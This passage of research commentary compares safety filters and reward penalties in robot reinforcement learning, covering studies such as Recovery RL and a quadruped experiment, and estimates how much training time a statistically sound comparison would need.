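None of these studies compared a penalty, a filter and both together on the same physical robot. *Recovery RL* comes closest, but its hardware comparison had only three runs per method and did not include a fixed penalty or a combination of blocking and penalising. Its count of violations leaves out the deliberate collisions used to train the safety critic. Both learners with a safety measure benefited from those collisions, so the omission doesn't bias the comparison between the two, but the count understates how many violations it took to learn safely.

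The Google team used a filter and a penalty together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. It did not run the unfiltered methods on the real quadruped because they couldn't complete ten runs without a fall, but it compared its filter with *Recovery RL*'s on the narrow-walking task. Counting falls would not have distinguished the two filters in the first batch of training, because the robot didn't fall with either. However, *Recovery RL*'s filter was in control for 75.6% of steps and the team's for 6.8%.

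Combining results from different laboratories doesn't solve the problem, because the robots, tasks and lower layers of protection differ, and only some policies had learned from demonstrations first. People's judgement also varies. An operator who knows that a robot has no filter may take over sooner, which would make penalty-only training look safer than it is.

A proper comparison would also take a long time, because accidents are fairly rare. The quadruped didn't fall during 45 minutes of learning the efficient gait, but its true rate could still have been as high as four falls an hour. If a filtered robot had one accident an hour and a penalised robot had two, researchers would need about 24 hours of training with each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The penalised robot would have about 48 accidents in that time, which is as long as it took to train all twelve HIL-SERL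 policies.
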